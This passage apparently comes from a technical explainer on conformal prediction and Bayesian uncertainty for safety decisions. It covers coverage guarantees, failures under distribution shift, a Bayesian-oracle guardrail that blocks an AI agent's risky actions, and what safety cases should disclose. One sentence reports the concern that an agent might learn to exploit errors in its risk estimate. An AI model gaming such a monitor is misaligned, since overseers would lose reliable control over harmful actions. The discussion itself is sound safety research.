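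Dropout intervals in Doyle's study were badly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.104 on the strongly shifted data. A conformal adjustment fitted on held-out cases reduced the ECE to 0.005.

For a classifier, the common split version of conformal prediction works as follows.

1. Choose an acceptable miss rate α, such as 0.1.
2. For each of n held-out cases, compute a score, for example 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true label.
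3. Sort the scores and take the k-th smallest as the cutoff, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up.
4. For a new case, return every label whose score is no higher than the cutoff.

With 99 held-out cases and α = 0.1, k is 90. If the 90th smallest score is 0.7, the prediction set contains every label with a probability of at least 0.3. A scan with probabilities of 0.55, 0.35 and 0.10 gets a set of two labels, and the system could refer it because the set has more than one.

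The guarantee, which *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) proves, is

1 − α ≤ P(the set contains the true label) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1)

The upper limit also requires that no scores tie. The limits hold because, if the new case comes from the same source as the held-out ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 ranks, so it falls among the lowest k with probability k/(n + 1). The formal condition is exchangeability, which *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) explains as a joint distribution that stays the same when the cases are reordered. A set of all possible labels would always satisfy the lower limit, so keeping the sets small still requires a good model.

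Conformal prediction can correct the intervals from a poor posterior on familiar data. *Bayesian Conformal Prediction as a Decision Risk Problem* (2026) reports a regression test with a wrong prior, where the intervals were meant to cover the truth 80% of the time. Ordinary Bayesian intervals covered it 49% of the time, and the conformal version covered it 81% of the time.

But the guarantee is an average over all cases and over possible held-out sets, which limits its value for a safety decision. For a 2% miss rate, 49 held-out cases are enough to apply the formula, but there is a 37% chance that the resulting cutoff misses more than 2% of future cases. The misses may also be concentrated among the cases the system decides alone. Suppose the system misses 20 of 1,000 cases, which meets the 2% target, and refers the 500 cases given more than one label. If all 20 misses are among the 500 it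 decides alone, 4% of its automatic decisions are wrong.

Better scoring can't fully solve this. *Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores* (Kaur, Jordan and Alaa, 2025) notes that no method can guarantee exact coverage for every individual case from a finite sample without assumptions about the data. The paper's method instead aims for better coverage where a classifier is confidently wrong.

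Coverage is worst for rare classes. *Empirically Validating Conformal Prediction on Modern Vision Architectures Under Distribution Shift* (Kasa and Taylor, 2023) used plant photographs in which 80% of the species account for only 11% of the images. With a 90% target, one Vision Transformer had an overall coverage of 89.9%, but 74% of the species fell below 90%, and the average coverage per species was 46%. A hospital could similarly meet its overall target while missing most cases of a rare disease.

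### What shift does to the guarantee

Distribution shift breaks the assumption that the new case is equally likely to take any rank. Kasa and Taylor found that coverage fell below the target even on a new ImageNet test set designed to match the original. With a 99% target, a ResNet-50's prediction sets covered only 97% of the new images, so they missed the correct label three times as often as the target allowed, even though the average set had grown from 32 labels to 51.

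It is hard to predict how much coverage will fall. Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, studied eight supply-chain prediction tasks before and during the COVID-19 pandemic. Coverage fell by 0.1 percentage points on one task and by 77 on another. Standard shift detectors detected a shift on all eight, but the strength of their signal was almost no help in predicting the size of the drop. The models were mainly boosted decision trees, so the numbers may not apply to neural networks.

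A conformal correction can remove protection that an approximate posterior provided. Scemama and Kapusta (2023) compared conformal sets with simpler ones that add labels, most probable first, until their probabilities sum to the target. On CIFAR-10 with a 95% target, a single network's simple sets contained the correct label for only 88% of familiar images, so the conformal correction enlarged them. The simple sets from mean-field inference, a small-batch version of HMC and a Laplace approximation covered 99%, so the correction shrank them. On corrupted images, the smaller sets lowered coverage by about 20 percentage points for the HMC version and about 10 for mean-field inference. On scans of organs from an unfamiliar angle, the correction lowered coverage by about 21 points for the HMC version but raised it by about 10 for a single network.

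A cautious system could return every label that appears in either set. The lower limit on coverage would still hold on familiar data, because adding labels never removes the right one, and under shift the combined sets would still include the under-confident model's wider sets. However, the larger sets would lead to more referrals. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (Siahkali, Verma and Gupta, 2026) uses unlabelled data from the new setting to reduce the loss of coverage, but its sets also become larger.

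### A bound on harm from a posterior over theories

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) start from a posterior over theories of how the world works, whereas conformal prediction doesn't account for why a model might be wrong. They want a guardrail that blocks an AI agent's action when the chance of harm is too high under any theory that is still plausible. They compare this to a committee in which one unknown member has the correct theory. The committee's highest estimate of harm can't be lower than the correct one, but a majority vote can go wrong if the member with the correct theory is in the minority.

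To decide which theories count as plausible, sort them by posterior probability, w₁ ≥ w₂ ≥ …, and keep theory n if

wₙ ≥ α · (w₁ + … + wₙ)

This α is separate from the conformal miss rate. Let δ be the acceptable chance that the bound fails. If α is below δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then the true theory stays in the kept set at all times with probability at least 1 − δ. When it does, the true chance of harm is no higher than the highest chance under any kept theory. The proof allows the data to change over time, which conformal prediction normally does not.

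If we treat the five ensemble members above as the only possible theories, each with prior and posterior probability 0.2, then with δ = 0.05, α has to be below 0.01. All five theories then stay in the set, and the bound is 0.2, so the guardrail blocks the action at a 2% threshold. A simpler bound in the same paper gives 0.2 × 0.2 / (0.05 × 0.2) = 4, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1.

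Approximating the posterior can change the maximum chance of harm across theories far more than the average. Suppose the exact posterior gives 1% to a theory under which the chance of harm is 0.9, and 99% to theories under which it is 0.001. The average is about 0.01. If an approximation leaves out the dangerous theory, the average falls by only about 0.009, but the maximum falls from 0.9 to 0.001. In general, if two posteriors differ by at most ε in the probability they give to any group of theories, their averages differ by at most ε, but there is no such limit on the difference between their maximums.

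An ensemble of five independent draws from that posterior would leave out the dangerous theory 95% of the time. The bound also requires a non-zero prior probability for the true theory, and an ensemble of five networks assigns zero probability to every theory outside it. The theorem therefore no longer supports taking a cautious maximum over an approximate posterior, though that may still be a sensible rule. Bengio and colleagues list approximation error as an open problem and say that finding the plausible theories is much harder than approximating the posterior. They also worry that an agent might learn to exploit errors in the risk estimate.

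Exact inference doesn't settle the practical question either. In their experiment, an agent chose one of ten actions at each step, and the run ended in an "explosion" if a reward was too high. There were only 1,024 theories, so the posterior was easy to compute exactly. When α was small, the guardrail blocked almost everything. At middling values, it performed about as well as a rule that used the plain average, sometimes with more explosions and sometimes with fewer.

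### What a safety case should disclose

A safety case is a documented argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Houben, Abrecht and colleagues (2021), in *Inspect, Understand, Overcome*, expect safety cases for neural networks to combine many safety mechanisms, since most mechanisms address only one weakness. The uncertainty estimate is one of these mechanisms, and knowing only that it is Bayesian is not enough to judge it.

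| Disclosure | Why a reviewer needs it |
|---|---|
| For an ensemble: the number of members, what differs between them, and any shared data or pretrained weights | Shared parts can give every member the same blind spot |
| For dropout: the rate, the layers and the number of passes | These settings largely determine the spread |
| The prior or weight decay | It controls weights that the data leave undetermined |
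| How the system combines members, and the temperature with the data used to fit it | Either choice can cancel a referral |
| The costs, the threshold, the expected share of referrals and the reviewers' error rate | A threshold is safe only if enough competent people can take the referred cases |
| The number of automatic decisions tested and how many were wrong, for each important group and each realistic shift | Overall accuracy and ECE can hide confident errors |
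| For conformal prediction: the target, the size and date of the held-out set, and coverage by class | The guarantee covers an average over similar cases |

Kirscher and colleagues ask papers to report, in particular, how they built the ensemble, because many papers in their field had used the wrong name for the method. Xu and colleagues describe a useful way to report errors by sorting predictions into four groups: right and certain, right and uncertain, wrong and uncertain, and wrong and certain. Predictions that are wrong and certain are the dangerous ones, so the safety case should include how many there are at the chosen threshold.

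The developer should also retrain the whole system with new random seeds and report how many referral decisions change. If a case goes to a doctor with some seeds but not others, its safety depends on chance. The simplest remedy is to refer every such case.
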